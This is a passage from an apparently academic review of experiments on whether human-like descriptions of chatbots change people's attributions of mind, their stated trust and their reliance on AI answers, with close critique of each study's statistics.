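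People prone to delusion are the hardest group to assess. Bender and Inie call the tendency to anthropomorphize chatbots "particularly perilous" for this group and point to recent reports of psychosis. The danger is plausible, since someone who already has trouble testing her ideas against reality may find it harder to treat a chatbot's claims about itself as mere text. But we can't tell from individual cases whether such people are generally less able to tell human beliefs from thin ones. That would require comparing them with other users on the same questions, which Bender and Inie don't do.

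### Having the distinction, stating it and using it

Most adults in these studies make at least part of the distinction. They readily say that a machine, whether an imaginary robot or ChatGPT, can know and reason, but they are much more reluctant to say that it can feel. There is far less evidence on whether they also distinguish knowing something from meaning it, standing by it or being responsible for it.

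The distinction is harder to put into words, partly because English has no everyday term for what the machine is supposed to lack. Reuter points out that in a large collection of American English, roughly 13,000 of the 21,011 uses of "consciousness" come from academic articles and scientific blogs, and that many people use the word to mean being awake. In a database of conversations with children and adolescents, "hurt" appears 4,348 times, while words like "conscious" appear only once, in a story that a nine-year-old reads aloud.

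Lay people can still give simple reasons for denying that a robot feels. When Sytsma asked participants why a simple robot couldn't feel pain, they tended to answer that it was metal, mechanical or not alive. Those answers don't explain what it means for the robot to "know" something. A lay user may be able to say "it knows things, but it doesn't feel anything" and have no ready way to say that it also isn't vouching for its answer.

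Whether people apply the distinction while talking to a chatbot matters most for the alleged harm, but the evidence on this question is the weakest. Colombatto and colleagues cite research in which reading as few as three answers from a language model led people to attribute more mental capacities to it. Their own data may show the same effect. Participants who had just finished the quiz gave ChatGPT an average of 24 for consciousness, while those who did the ratings first gave it 19. The difference was statistically significant in one test but not in another. If the effect is real, it is remarkable, because "ChatGPT" had only chosen between pairs of countries in the quiz.

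A chatbot's wording may also affect how conscious it seems. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, chatbots seem more conscious when they use emotional language, refer to their own past or add remarks like "I might be wrong". Expressing uncertainty in this way poses a problem for designers, since a model that admits uncertainty is usually more useful. But in the survey summarised in *AI models as consciousness attributors*, the same cue could make a chatbot seem more conscious to some people and less so to others.

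Shevlin gives a reason to expect that people will struggle to keep the distinction in mind. He calls an attribution "ironic" when the speaker doesn't literally mean it, as when a reader worries about a character in a novel, and "unironic" when the speaker would stand by it if asked. Readers can easily stay detached from a novel, but a companion app refers to itself as "I", remembers the user's birthday and asks about her day, so she would have to keep suppressing her ordinary social reactions to treat it as fiction. Shevlin admits that many users may be unsure how seriously they mean what they say.

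This is an argument about human psychology rather than a measurement. It is strongest for companion apps, which companies design to encourage attachment, and weaker for uses such as converting ounces to grams, where the user has little to suppress. The Global Dialogues result is consistent with Shevlin's view, since a third of participants remembered having believed that their chatbot was conscious. But the survey relied on memory, and it asked about consciousness rather than what people thought the chatbot meant by "I believe".

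## Experiments on whether human-like descriptions change opinions and trust

Surveys of what people think ChatGPT can do don't show where those ideas came from. People may have got them from headlines, from the chatbot's manner, or from watching it solve a problem they couldn't. To find out how much headlines contribute, researchers have to describe the same system in different words to different people and compare their answers. A few studies have done this, but none has yet shown whether changing a single word leads people to accept a wrong answer.

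### Choosing between two products

Inie and colleagues found no overall effect of human-like wording on trust. They invented 16 products and arranged them in eight pairs, such as two military drones or two shopping apps. For each product they wrote a human-like pitch and a plain one, both under 80 words. For example, a restaurant app called re-Commender "understands your dining preferences" in the human-like pitch and "creates a model of your dining inclinations" in the plain one. Each human-like pitch had four or five such phrases. Participants saw all eight pairs, with the human-like pitch randomly assigned to one product in each pair and the plain pitch to the other. If the wording made no difference, participants should have favoured the product with the human-like pitch about half the time.

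Across two studies, participants chose the human-like pitch about as often as the plain one. Asked which product they would trust for themselves, they chose the human-like pitch 2,544 times (51.0%) and the plain one 2,441 times (49.0%). Asked which product would give better output, they chose the human-like pitch 50.9% of the time. The number of choices was fairly large, which makes it less likely that the studies missed a real difference. If each choice is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) for personal trust is about 49.6 to 52.4%. A general preference of 55% for human-like wording would fit the data poorly.

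One kind of pitch, which used words like "knows" and "understands" to describe the system as a thinker, seemed to do better in Study 1. Participants picked it in 56.5% of the choices about personal trust and 55.0% of those about output, and both results were statistically significant. Study 2 did not replicate this, with figures of 49.8% and 50.9%.

Inie and colleagues changed which products got which kind of wording between the studies. Study 1 described apps for restaurants, shares, household budgets and email as thinkers. Study 2 described these four apps as agents that "monitor" or "choose" things, and described tutoring and shopping apps as thinkers instead. The human-like descriptions of the first four apps did well again in Study 2, with 55.0% of the choices about personal trust, even though the verbs had changed. So the Study 1 result may have had more to do with those apps than with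 words for thinking. Thinker wording keeps a significant lead when the two studies are combined, but the lead comes from Study 1.

Age was the only participant characteristic significantly linked to preferences. People aged 61 to 65 strongly preferred the human-like pitches, while people over 65 strongly preferred the plain ones. These groups had only 26 and 37 members, and the paper contains dozens of statistical tests, so chance is a good explanation for this strange pattern.

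Some of the plain pitches differed from their human-like counterparts in more than how human they sounded. The human-like pitch for an email assistant called Cameron said it ran on "artificial intelligence", while the plain one said "automatic pattern matching". One participant who read the plain pitch wrote that they would trust Cameron with their data "more than any AI", apparently without realising that Cameron was an AI. A vote like that reflects dislike of AI rather than a preference for plain verbs. The plain pitch also replaced "machine learning" with "machine conditioning", an odd phrase that may have put other readers off. Problems like these could have hidden a small effect in either direction.

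The result is also limited because participants had to choose one of the two products. Many explained that they distrusted both and had picked the one that could do less damage. One wrote, "I would trust AI more to transport goods than people." The experiment therefore measured which pitch people preferred, not how much they trusted either product. It also suggests that what a product does matters more to people than the verbs in its description.

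### The same articles in two wordings

Pitches are very short, and readers know they are being sold something. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead used seven or eight pages of extracts from real articles, including a news feature and a company's press release. The final sample was 815 people in the United States with no background in computer science. They had presumably read the text, because the researchers had already excluded people who did badly on a comprehension test.

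The articles were about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and purchases. Hou and colleagues edited each set into a human-like version and a plain one with the same content. They swapped verbs, so a model "thinks about" a problem in one version and "processes" it in the other. They also changed who was acting, from a model performing a task to people using the model to perform it. One passage describes models that learn to add only after unusually long training. In the human-like version, they struggle and then "have an epiphany, as if a lightbulb had switched on", whereas in the plain version their accuracy stays low and then suddenly improves.

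Participants answered questions measuring 13 outcomes before and after reading. The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will match or replace doctors, teachers and other experts, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues compared how much answers changed among readers of the human-like version and readers of the plain one. For language models, for instance, opinions of AI's effect on society improved by 0.13 points on a five-point scale in both groups.

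To judge whether such results really support "no difference", Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors. A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another:

BF = P(data if wording makes no difference) / P(data if wording makes some difference)

A factor of 1 favours neither hypothesis. Hou and colleagues follow the convention that a factor between 1/3 and 3 is inconclusive, one above 3 is moderate evidence and one above 10 is strong evidence. An ordinary significance test can't provide evidence for "no difference" in this way, because a non-significant result may only mean there were too few data.

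With both technologies pooled, 12 of the 13 outcomes had Bayes factors between 3.8 and 9.2 in favour of no difference. The factor for whether AI will be as good as human teachers was 1.8, which is inconclusive. The outcomes overlap, because one is the average of six others. For AI's effect on society, the factor was 8.2. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now be about 89% confident that wording makes no difference to this opinion (8.2 / (8.2 + 1) ≈ 0.89). Someone who had been 80% confident that wording does make a difference should now be about 33% confident.

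These numbers depend on what counts as "some difference". Hou and colleagues assumed that the possible effects follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of one eighth of the scale's width, or half a point on a five-point scale. This means half of the possible effects are bigger than about a third of a point, which is a large effect to expect from changing verbs. Halving the standard deviation weakened the evidence for no difference. For the language-model articles on their own, the number of outcomes with at least moderate evidence for no difference fell from seven to two, though the evidence didn't favour a difference for any outcome. The experiment is therefore good evidence against large immediate effects, but much weaker evidence against small ones.

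Hou and colleagues checked whether a single session of reading could change people's opinions of AI at all by giving 97 of the participants articles about its dangers, including one on the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warnings when he left Google. These readers' opinions of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points, with a Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change. Their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points, with a Bayes factor of 37. The questions about testing differed before and after the reading, which could have produced a fall by itself, but the other four groups answered the same questions and became slightly more confident.

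On those two subjects, a text can change people's minds within an hour, and the change is about as big as the wording effects that Hou and colleagues looked for and didn't find. But the danger articles did not clearly shift the other 11 outcomes. The evidence favoured no change for three of them and was inconclusive for eight. If an alarming text doesn't measurably alter readers' views on who is to blame when AI causes harm, it is less surprising that a change of verbs doesn't either.

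Hou and colleagues also looked for a feedback loop, in which people who read human-like wording start to write that way themselves. Participants described a picture of a conversation with a chatbot before and after reading, and a language model counted the human-like phrases. For the articles about language models, the Bayes factor was 18 in favour of no difference between the versions, while for those about recommendation systems it was inconclusive. Readers of the danger articles used more human-like phrases afterwards. Hou and colleagues call this evidence strong, but the Bayes factor was 2.7, which is inconclusive on their own scale.

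The two versions may have differed less than they appear to, because the plain one still contained established terms like "artificial intelligence", "neural network" and "deep learning", all of which borrow from human minds or brains.

### Companions, tools and machines

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) made three animated videos that differed in much more than their verbs. Each was under five minutes long, with the same narrator and a similar opening and ending. The machine video explained how a model predicts the next word. The tool video listed uses for language models and gave tips on getting good answers. In the companion video, the narrator called models "social and intelligent beings" and compared using one to "talking to a close friend who truly cares about you". The model appeared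 as a robot in this video and as a box in the other two.

Chen and colleagues based the videos on Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances. The companion video goes well beyond the intentional stance. People can take that stance to predict a chess computer's moves without supposing that it cares about them.

In the first study, from November 2024, 470 US adults with little knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or none. They then rated how capable language models were of 40 things, such as reasoning, feeling happy or getting tired, on a scale from 1 to 7. People who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for the other groups. They gave higher ratings for thinking (5.00 against 4.47) and emotions (2.15 against 1.62), but not for bodily states like tiredness, which all the groups rated close to 1. The machine and tool videos made little difference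 to how much of a mind people saw in the models.

Some of the companion group may have been repeating what they had heard. The instructions told viewers to draw on their experience and on "what you just learned in the video", so a cooperative participant might have treated the survey partly as a test of memory. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis without five capacities that the video had mentioned, and the difference remained. The viewers therefore drew conclusions beyond what they had heard, but they may not have held them firmly, since anyone who has just heard that a model is a caring friend can guess which other answers would fit.

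The companion group reported the least trust, though they should have reported the most if seeing a mind in a model led people to trust it. On a seven-point scale, their agreement with "I trust the results from LLMs" averaged 4.31, compared with 4.77 for the tool group. The machine group and the people who watched no video fell in between. It is unclear whether the companion video lowered trust or the tool video raised it, but the second is quite plausible because the tool video described many useful applications and taught people how to improve a poor answer.

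### What people did with the answers

The second study, from August 2025, also measured reliance. Chen and colleagues showed the videos to a new sample of 604 people, again with a group that watched nothing, and gave everyone eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers each. One was whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Each question came with a reply from a fictitious language model called Theta. Half of the replies were correct, and half contradicted themselves, for example by saying that diving was possible and then mentioning a complete ban. Chen and colleagues counted how often participants' final answers matched Theta's.

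The videos made no significant difference overall:

| Video | Answers that matched Theta's |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

The tool video produced the highest stated trust in the first study, but the people who watched it in the second study relied on Theta slightly less than any other group. That difference is small enough to be chance, and the two studies had different participants. Still, the video with the highest trust ratings did not lead people to agree with Theta more often.

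Chen and colleagues found one effect on reliance. Participants overall followed 85% of Theta's consistent replies and 62% of its self-contradictory ones. The machine group followed 87% and 57%, a significantly larger drop. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of a model as a machine may help people stay vigilant.

Greater vigilance doesn't necessarily mean better answers. Half of Theta's self-contradictory replies still gave the right answer, and because each question had only two options, participants who rejected that answer got the question wrong. In their main analysis, Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the videos changed over-reliance, which was common. Across groups, participants agreed with Theta about 80% of the time when it was wrong and 71% when it was right, a difference that was not statistically reliable. The researchers had chosen questions that few people could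 answer from memory, and mistakes had little consequence for participants, so these rates may not apply to someone asking about her medication.

### Competent or well-meaning

Describing a system in human-like terms may affect people's trust in its competence differently from their trust in its good intentions. Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then asked them about driver-assistance systems. The experiment stems from a philosophical worry that trustworthiness requires goodwill, while a machine can be reliable just by working well.

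The label "trustworthy" did not significantly change how much people blamed the AI in three scenarios, how confident they felt about using it or how competent they thought it was. It raised agreement on two of eight questions about accepting the technology, which were whether it would be easy to learn and whether such systems "care about our well-being". The result for ease of learning only just reached significance (p = 0.048), which could easily happen by chance among eight questions. The result for caring was stronger, but Dorsch and Deroy point out that their own text may have caused it, because the guidelines for trustworthy AI included the statement that it "should care about ethical norms".

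Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, found a similar difference between perceived goodwill and perceived competence among 270 Reddit users who saw an assistant embedded in an online platform. People who found the assistant more human-like also tended to think it more benevolent, but not reliably more able, once Mao and colleagues controlled for how intelligent it seemed. This is a correlation, and it concerns the design of an assistant rather than a description of one. Still, it suggests a way to interpret Chen and colleagues' first study. The companion video could lead viewers to think a model is kind without making them more willing to trust its results.

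### What nobody has varied

The experiments differ so much that their results can't simply be added up:

| Experiment | What differed | Mind attribution | Trust | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inie and colleagues | Four or five phrases in a short pitch | Not measured | No overall preference | Not measured |
| Hou and colleagues | Wording throughout several pages | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
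| Chen and colleagues | The whole message of a video | Higher after the companion video | Higher after the tool video than the companion one | No overall difference |
| Dorsch and Deroy | A label and its definition | Only a question about caring, which rose | No effect on perceived competence | Not measured |

The gaps in the row for Hou and colleagues make their result harder to interpret. They did not ask how human-like the models seemed, so it is unclear whether the wording failed to change how readers saw the models, or changed it without affecting their opinions about jobs, safety and society. They came closest to asking about a mind when they asked how responsible the AI itself is for harm. Readers who had come to see the AI as an independent agent might blame it more, but the pooled Bayes factor was 7.3 in favour of no difference.

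Chen and colleagues did measure mind attribution, but their result can't be traced to any particular word. The companion video had a robot, a promise of friendship and talk of a loneliness crisis. Even the machine video included human-like verbs, since its narrator explained that a mechanism called attention helps the model to "pay attention" to clues. Chen and colleagues say the companion video was inspired by real texts, including advertising for the companion app Replika and a blog post defending the phrase "the model knows X from its training data". The video imitates the advertising fairly well but represents the blog post poorly, because the blogger may have meant something much weaker than human knowledge by "knows".

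No experiment appears to have compared people's responses to a report about a model's internals with and without the word "believes". Inie and colleagues mention "believe" as an example of thinker wording, but none of their pitches includes it. The human-like articles about language models in Hou and colleagues' experiment relied on verbs like "think", "understand" and "reason".

Results for these other verbs may not carry over to "believes". Chen and colleagues grouped the 40 capacities by how similarly people rated them. "Knowing things" was grouped with computing and remembering, while "holding beliefs" was grouped with free will, self-awareness and the emotions. Lay readers may therefore take "believes" to suggest a more human kind of mind than "knows" does. If so, the experiments so far could underestimate the effect of "believes".

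A research finding is also a different kind of claim from a product pitch. A user can understand roughly what it would mean for a restaurant app to know her preferences, because she can check whether she likes the restaurants it suggests. "Claude believes it is being tested" describes something she can't observe, and it might make her more suspicious of Claude. If some readers became more trusting and others less so, an experiment that compared only average trust could miss both changes.

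A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could give people two versions of the same press release, one in which the model "believes" that a statement is false and one in which a probe trained on the model's internals classifies it as false. They could then ask participants whether they expect the model to give the same answer to a reworded question and to mention any doubts it has. Finally, participants could accept or reject the model's answers, some of which would be wrong.

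### Could small effects build up?

People generally form their views of AI from more than one article or video. Hou and colleagues accept that human-like wording could still affect readers gradually, through continued exposure, and add that even a small effect could matter when very many people read such texts.

In Hou and colleagues' sample, 89% of participants had used a chatbot, and most had probably seen years of headlines about machines that think. The experiment compared people who read one additional text with human-like descriptions to people who read a plain one, so it could not have detected any effect that earlier headlines had already had on the opinions of both groups.

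Whether small effects add up depends on how quickly they fade. Suppose each article shifts a reader's opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, too little for these experiments to detect. If nothing faded, 20 articles would shift it by a whole point. If half of the accumulated shift faded before each new article, the total would never exceed 0.1 points, because 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.0125 and so on adds up to 0.1. If only a tenth faded, the limit would be 0.5 points, a larger shift than the danger articles produced.

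Chen and colleagues' second study found a little evidence of fading. Some participants rated the models' capacities straight after the video, while others first answered the questions with Theta's help. In the companion group, the average rating for thinking was 5.83 among those who rated immediately and 5.41 among those who used Theta first. The tool group showed a similar drop. Neither drop was large, and the groups taken together showed no reliable drop. Theta contradicted itself in half of its replies, so using a better assistant might have strengthened the video's message instead.

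Opinions don't show a steady build-up over time either. Between November 2024 and August 2025, the average rating for models' thinking capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22, despite nine more months of headlines. The two samples were not selected in quite the same way, and many other things could have lowered the ratings. For example, people who read that "the AI thinks" may also read stories about chatbots inventing facts, such as a lawyer submitting a chatbot's made-up cases to a court.

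Repeated exposure to human-like wording could matter, but these experiments give no evidence that it does. A proper test would have to last for months. For example, a newspaper could send its subscribers the same AI stories in either human-like or plain wording, and researchers could measure their opinions soon after each story and again just before the next one, to see how much of any change lasts.

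## Whether seeing a mind in a chatbot makes people rely on it more

If a headline or a chatbot itself leads people to see more of a mind in the chatbot, this harms them only if they accept answers they would otherwise have rejected and enough of those answers are wrong. Many studies of trust don't measure either of these conditions.

### Why more trust is not itself harm

In a hypothetical example, two people use an assistant that answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. For each question, each person either accepts the assistant's answer or gives the opposite one.

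| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (out of 80) | 76 | 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted (out of 20) | 18 | 8 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 2 | 12 |
| Final score | 78 | 84 |
| Over-reliance | 90% | 40% |

The final score is the number of right answers accepted plus the number of wrong answers rejected. Over-reliance is the share of wrong answers accepted, which for A is 18 out of 20. A trusts the assistant more than B does, accepting 94 answers to B's 80, but scores lower. She would have scored slightly higher, 80, by accepting every answer.

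Now suppose both keep their habits but get an assistant that is right 99 times out of 100. A, who accepts 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, would score about 94 on average. B, who accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, would score about 90. A still over-relies far more than B, but she now scores higher, as she would with any assistant that is right more than about 91% of the time. Avoiding over-reliance doesn't guarantee a good score either. Someone who rejected all 100 of the first assistant's answers would not over-rely at all, but would score 20.

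A accepts wrong answers almost as readily as right ones. An experiment that finds only that people trust a chatbot more can't show whether they now accept more wrong answers, as A does, or have just stopped rejecting good ones.

### Intelligence, feelings and advice

Colombatto and colleagues' survey of 410 US adults about ChatGPT's mental states also tested whether they took its advice. Participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw ChatGPT's supposed choice and could change their own. The researchers controlled this advice by taking it from people who had completed the quiz earlier. It was right 62% of the time, about as often as participants' first answers. When it disagreed with them, they switched 58% of the time.

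People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more often. Each extra point on the 100-point scale went with an increase of 0.31 percentage points in the switching rate (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.46), so a rating 20 points higher went with about six more switches per 100 disagreements. People who gave higher ratings for feelings such as fear and happiness switched less often, with a coefficient of −1.04 (−2.04 to −0.04). This coefficient is larger but much less precise, and the two aren't directly comparable because the statistical model let each slope vary with the other rating. Colombatto and colleagues describe the link with feelings as weak.

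The correlation between attributing consciousness to the chatbot and taking its advice was −0.10, which accounts for about 1% of the variation between people. The p-value of 0.043 is hard to interpret because the researchers enlarged the sample after their first 200 participants gave an inconclusive result. The Bayes factor is a better guide. It indicates that the data fit the hypothesis of no correlation roughly 50 times better than the hypothesis of a positive one.

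Among the same people, those who thought ChatGPT more conscious also reported more trust in its advice in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they didn't follow its advice more often. Trust in ChatGPT on this particular quiz did correlate with taking its advice (0.58). Researchers who had only asked about trust might well have concluded that seeing consciousness in a chatbot makes people rely on it more.

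Similarly, people who frequently used companion apps attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT but took its advice less. How often people used ordinary chatbots was not reliably linked to either.

All these links are correlational, because Colombatto and colleagues measured what people thought of ChatGPT without trying to change it. Someone who has found ChatGPT good at geography will probably rate it highly for "knowing" and also take its advice about populations. In that case, her past experience would explain both. Asking whether ChatGPT can know, remember and reason also comes close to asking whether it is a competent adviser. The quiz was about facts, and Colombatto and colleagues accept that seeing emotions in a chatbot might matter more when the advice is about a relationship.

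Following the advice did not make participants less accurate on average. Their accuracy was 62.7% before the advice and 63.1% after it, because the adviser was about as accurate as they were. The study therefore shows who relies more on a chatbot, but not who relies on it too much.

Experiments that change how much of a mind people see are better evidence of cause. Chen and colleagues' companion video changed this without increasing reliance overall, which fits Colombatto and colleagues' finding about consciousness. The specific capacities that a reader infers from "the model believes" may therefore matter more than how much of a mind she sees overall. She may rely on the model more if she infers that it has good information, but there is little reason to expect this if she infers that it has feelings.

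### Trust in ability and trust in goodwill

Recent experiments suggest that seeming human raises people's opinion of a chatbot's goodwill more than their opinion of its ability. These two judgments can differ, as when a patient trusts her doctor's knowledge of medicine but doubts that he cares about her.

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, instructed a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence. Fifty-eight people talked to every combination and rated each on seven-point scales. Raising competence from minimal to maximal increased trust by 2.3 points but had no reliable effect on how human the chatbot seemed. Raising warmth from minimal to maximal made it seem 1.3 points more human and increased trust by only 0.6 points.

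Another 57 people talked to versions of the chatbot that varied in empathy. The chatbot seemed more human both when it said it shared the user's feelings and when it identified them, but it seemed more trustworthy only when it identified them.

Kadambi and colleagues changed the chatbot itself, so these differences are effects and not just correlations. But the effects are on stated trust, and most of the gain from competence came between the minimal and medium levels. Part of the result is that people distrust a chatbot instructed to perform poorly.

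Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot had a photo of a person or a picture of a computer, was called David or a bot with a number, and wrote in a friendly or procedural style. None of these cues reliably changed trust in its competence or goodwill. But people who found the chatbot more human tended to trust it more, with a correlation of 0.39 for competence and 0.59 for goodwill.

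One explanation is that some people are more inclined than others both to see something human in a machine and to trust it. In that case, making the chatbot more human-like would do little to increase trust. Another is that the cues were too weak. The fully human-like version seemed only about 0.35 standard deviations more human than the fully machine-like one. If perceived human-likeness caused trust in competence as strongly as the correlation suggests, that difference would raise trust by only about 0.14 standard deviations (0.35 × 0.39). With roughly 157 people per version, a comparison between two versions would usually miss an effect that small.

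The results on risk further complicate the claim of harm. People who trusted the chatbot's competence more saw its recommended investment as less risky. Reani and colleagues write in their abstract that trust in its goodwill also lowers perceived risk, but in their regressions that trust was linked to slightly higher perceived risk or had no reliable link to it, depending on the other variables they controlled for. Overall, people who found the chatbot more human saw very slightly more risk in its advice (a correlation of 0.10), most clearly if they rated their own financial knowledge highly. Participants didn't invest any money, and the researchers didn't ask whether they would follow the recommendation.

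In a study of 270 Reddit users by Mao and colleagues, with perceived intelligence held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in human-likeness went with an increase of 0.34 in perceived benevolence, but only 0.07 in perceived integrity and 0.02 in perceived ability. The same increase in perceived intelligence went with an increase of 0.65 in perceived ability. On seven-point scales, users gave the assistant an average of 5.4 for ability and 2.6 for human-likeness, so people can evidently think an assistant competent without finding it much like a person. The links between these ratings are again correlational. The researchers did vary how many functions the assistant had and whether it explained its output, but neither reliably changed any kind of trust.

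Good output may lead people both to see a mind in a chatbot and to trust it. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, showed 306 people translations in a plain text interface with no face, voice or persona. Some translations stayed close to the original, while others read easily but left more out. With simple stories, people rated the faithful translations higher. They also credited the system that produced them with more capacity to understand and plan, and trusted it more, although it looked no more human. A survey of its users could find that those who saw more of a mind in it trusted it more, even if the only cause was that they had seen better translations.

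### "I", a voice and "I'm not sure, but"

A chatbot's own wording could affect reliance more directly than a newspaper's, because users read it as they decide whether to accept an answer. In an early test, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (*Believing Anthropomorphism*, 2024) had 2,165 US adults each ask an imitation language model 20 set questions about health, medications, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone got the same answers, except that they began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Some participants only read the answers, and others also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud.

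The voice made the system seem more human, though by less than one point on a 25-point scale, and made its answers seem more accurate. Using "I" had no overall effect on either impression. It made answers about medications seem more accurate and less risky to rely on, but answers about careers seem less accurate and riskier. Neither the voice nor "I" changed how trustworthy people found the system as a whole or had an overall effect on whether they would check its answers elsewhere.

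Later writers have overstated these results. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) cites the experiment among the evidence that "I" and emotional language make a model's output seem more credible and less risky. That matches the results for answers about medications but not for those about careers. Cohn and colleagues also found that people who rated the system as more human-like thought it more trustworthy. This correlation is partly built into the measure, because competence was one of the five ratings that made up the human-likeness score.

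*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for the same two cues among 1,530 adults. The voice made the system seem more human-like and more accurate, while "I" had no overall effect. Adults aged 18 to 26 saw the system as less human and trusted it less than older generations did, so growing up with chatbots has not obviously made people more credulous about them.

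"I" can even come with a drop in reliance, if the chatbot uses it to express doubt. In September 2023, researchers gave 404 people eight difficult medical questions with yes-or-no answers. Most participants also saw answers from a fictitious AI search engine, which was right half the time. In one group, half of the engine's answers opened with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but". In another, half opened with an impersonal phrase like "It's not clear, but". The results were:

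| What participants saw | Agreed with the engine | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no doubts | 81% | 64% |
| Some answers with "I'm not sure, but" | 75% | 73% |
| Some answers with "It's not clear, but" | 78% | 68% |
| No answers from the engine | 58% | 74% |

The drop in agreement and the gain in accuracy were statistically significant for the first-person phrase but not for the impersonal one. But the two groups that saw expressions of doubt didn't differ reliably from each other on either measure, so this doesn't show that "I" made the difference.

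The experiment also measured over-reliance, which most studies leave out. On questions that the engine got wrong, people who saw no expressions of doubt were right only 33% of the time, so they accepted about two thirds of its wrong answers. People who worked without the engine were right on 65% of the same questions. First-person expressions of doubt helped even though the researchers added them at random to right and wrong answers. A chatbot that expressed doubt mainly when it was likely to be wrong should help more.

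Participants who saw "I'm not sure, but" found the engine no more human-like than participants who didn't. This seems to conflict with the finding in *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* that such remarks make a chatbot seem more conscious, but the two studies used different questionnaires, so both results could be right. If both are, the same words could lead people to see more of a mind in a chatbot and to rely on it less.

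How sure a chatbot sounds seems to matter much more than whether it says "I". *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people would rely on an answer after different opening phrases, from 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's" to 96% for "I am certain it's". Phrases without "I" had a similar range, from 4% for "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's" to 92% for "With high certainty it's". The percentages all go up in steps of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, but the gap between 4% and 96% is far too large to be chance.

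The effect of a chatbot saying "I believe it's Paris" is hard to study because people often say "I believe" to signal that they aren't quite sure. If the phrase changed how much people relied on the chatbot's answers, the reason could be the confidence it expresses rather than people seeing a mind in the chatbot.

### When people prefer a machine

People sometimes follow advice more when it comes from something that is obviously a machine, which counts against the idea that they rely on chatbots because chatbots seem human. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to make estimates, such as how popular a song would become, and then gave them advice. People moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced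 forecasters followed the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

The algorithms in those experiments gave numbers and did not converse, so the preference may not carry over to chatbots. Reani and colleagues mention more recent work in which people found AI-written medical advice more trustworthy than doctors' advice, whether or not it was correct. That is weaker evidence of a preference for machines as such, because doctors' and models' answers also differ in length, tone and detail. To test for such a preference, researchers have to give everyone the same advice and change only its supposed source.

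Colombatto and colleagues told participants that advice came from ChatGPT when it really came from people. To test the effect of ChatGPT's name, they needed only to add a second group that knew the true source. Without one, we can't tell whether the name made participants more willing to switch, less willing, or neither.

People may also trust a machine for reasons unrelated to seeing a mind in it. They may expect it to be as accurate as a calculator, or assume that a program has no motive to flatter them. Both assumptions can be wrong about a language model. Someone who holds them might rely on a chatbot too much because she underestimates how closely its failings resemble a person's.

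### What a model "knows" and what users think it knows

People can also overestimate the accuracy of a chatbot's answers just because of how it explains them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares two measures of confidence in the same answer. Model confidence is the probability the model gives its chosen answer relative to the alternatives. Human confidence is how likely a person thinks the answer is to be right after reading the model's explanation, without seeing the model's probability. In one made-up example from the paper, the model gives its answer a probability of 0.46 and the reader gives it 0.95.

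They define two gaps between the model and its users. The calibration gap concerns whether confidence matches accuracy. If a model gives ten answers a probability of 0.6 each and six are right, it is well calibrated, but users who give each answer 0.9 are overconfident. The discrimination gap concerns how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Users who give every answer 0.9 can't separate them, even if the model's probabilities could. User A, who accepted 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, also discriminates poorly.

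In experiments with 301 people, Steyvers and colleagues found that participants tended to overestimate the accuracy of GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made participants more confident, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. The researchers then had the models write explanations that sounded unsure, fairly sure or very sure. When the wording matched the model's own confidence, participants overestimated its accuracy less and were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

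The questions probably made the overestimation look worse than it is in ordinary use. The researchers chose them to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63% right. A participant who rightly thought that her chatbot usually answers her questions correctly would still overestimate its accuracy on this set. The models tested are also old by now.

In a press release from UC Irvine (2025), where he works, Steyvers described "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know". What a model "knows" in the experiments is a probability, so the press release uses the word in a minimal sense, though it is written for the general public. The word can't have caused the overestimation, which came from the explanations that participants read. Steyvers and colleagues showed that a longer explanation is enough to make people overconfident, but they didn't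 vary how human the models seemed, so their results neither support nor rule out a further effect of seeing a mind.

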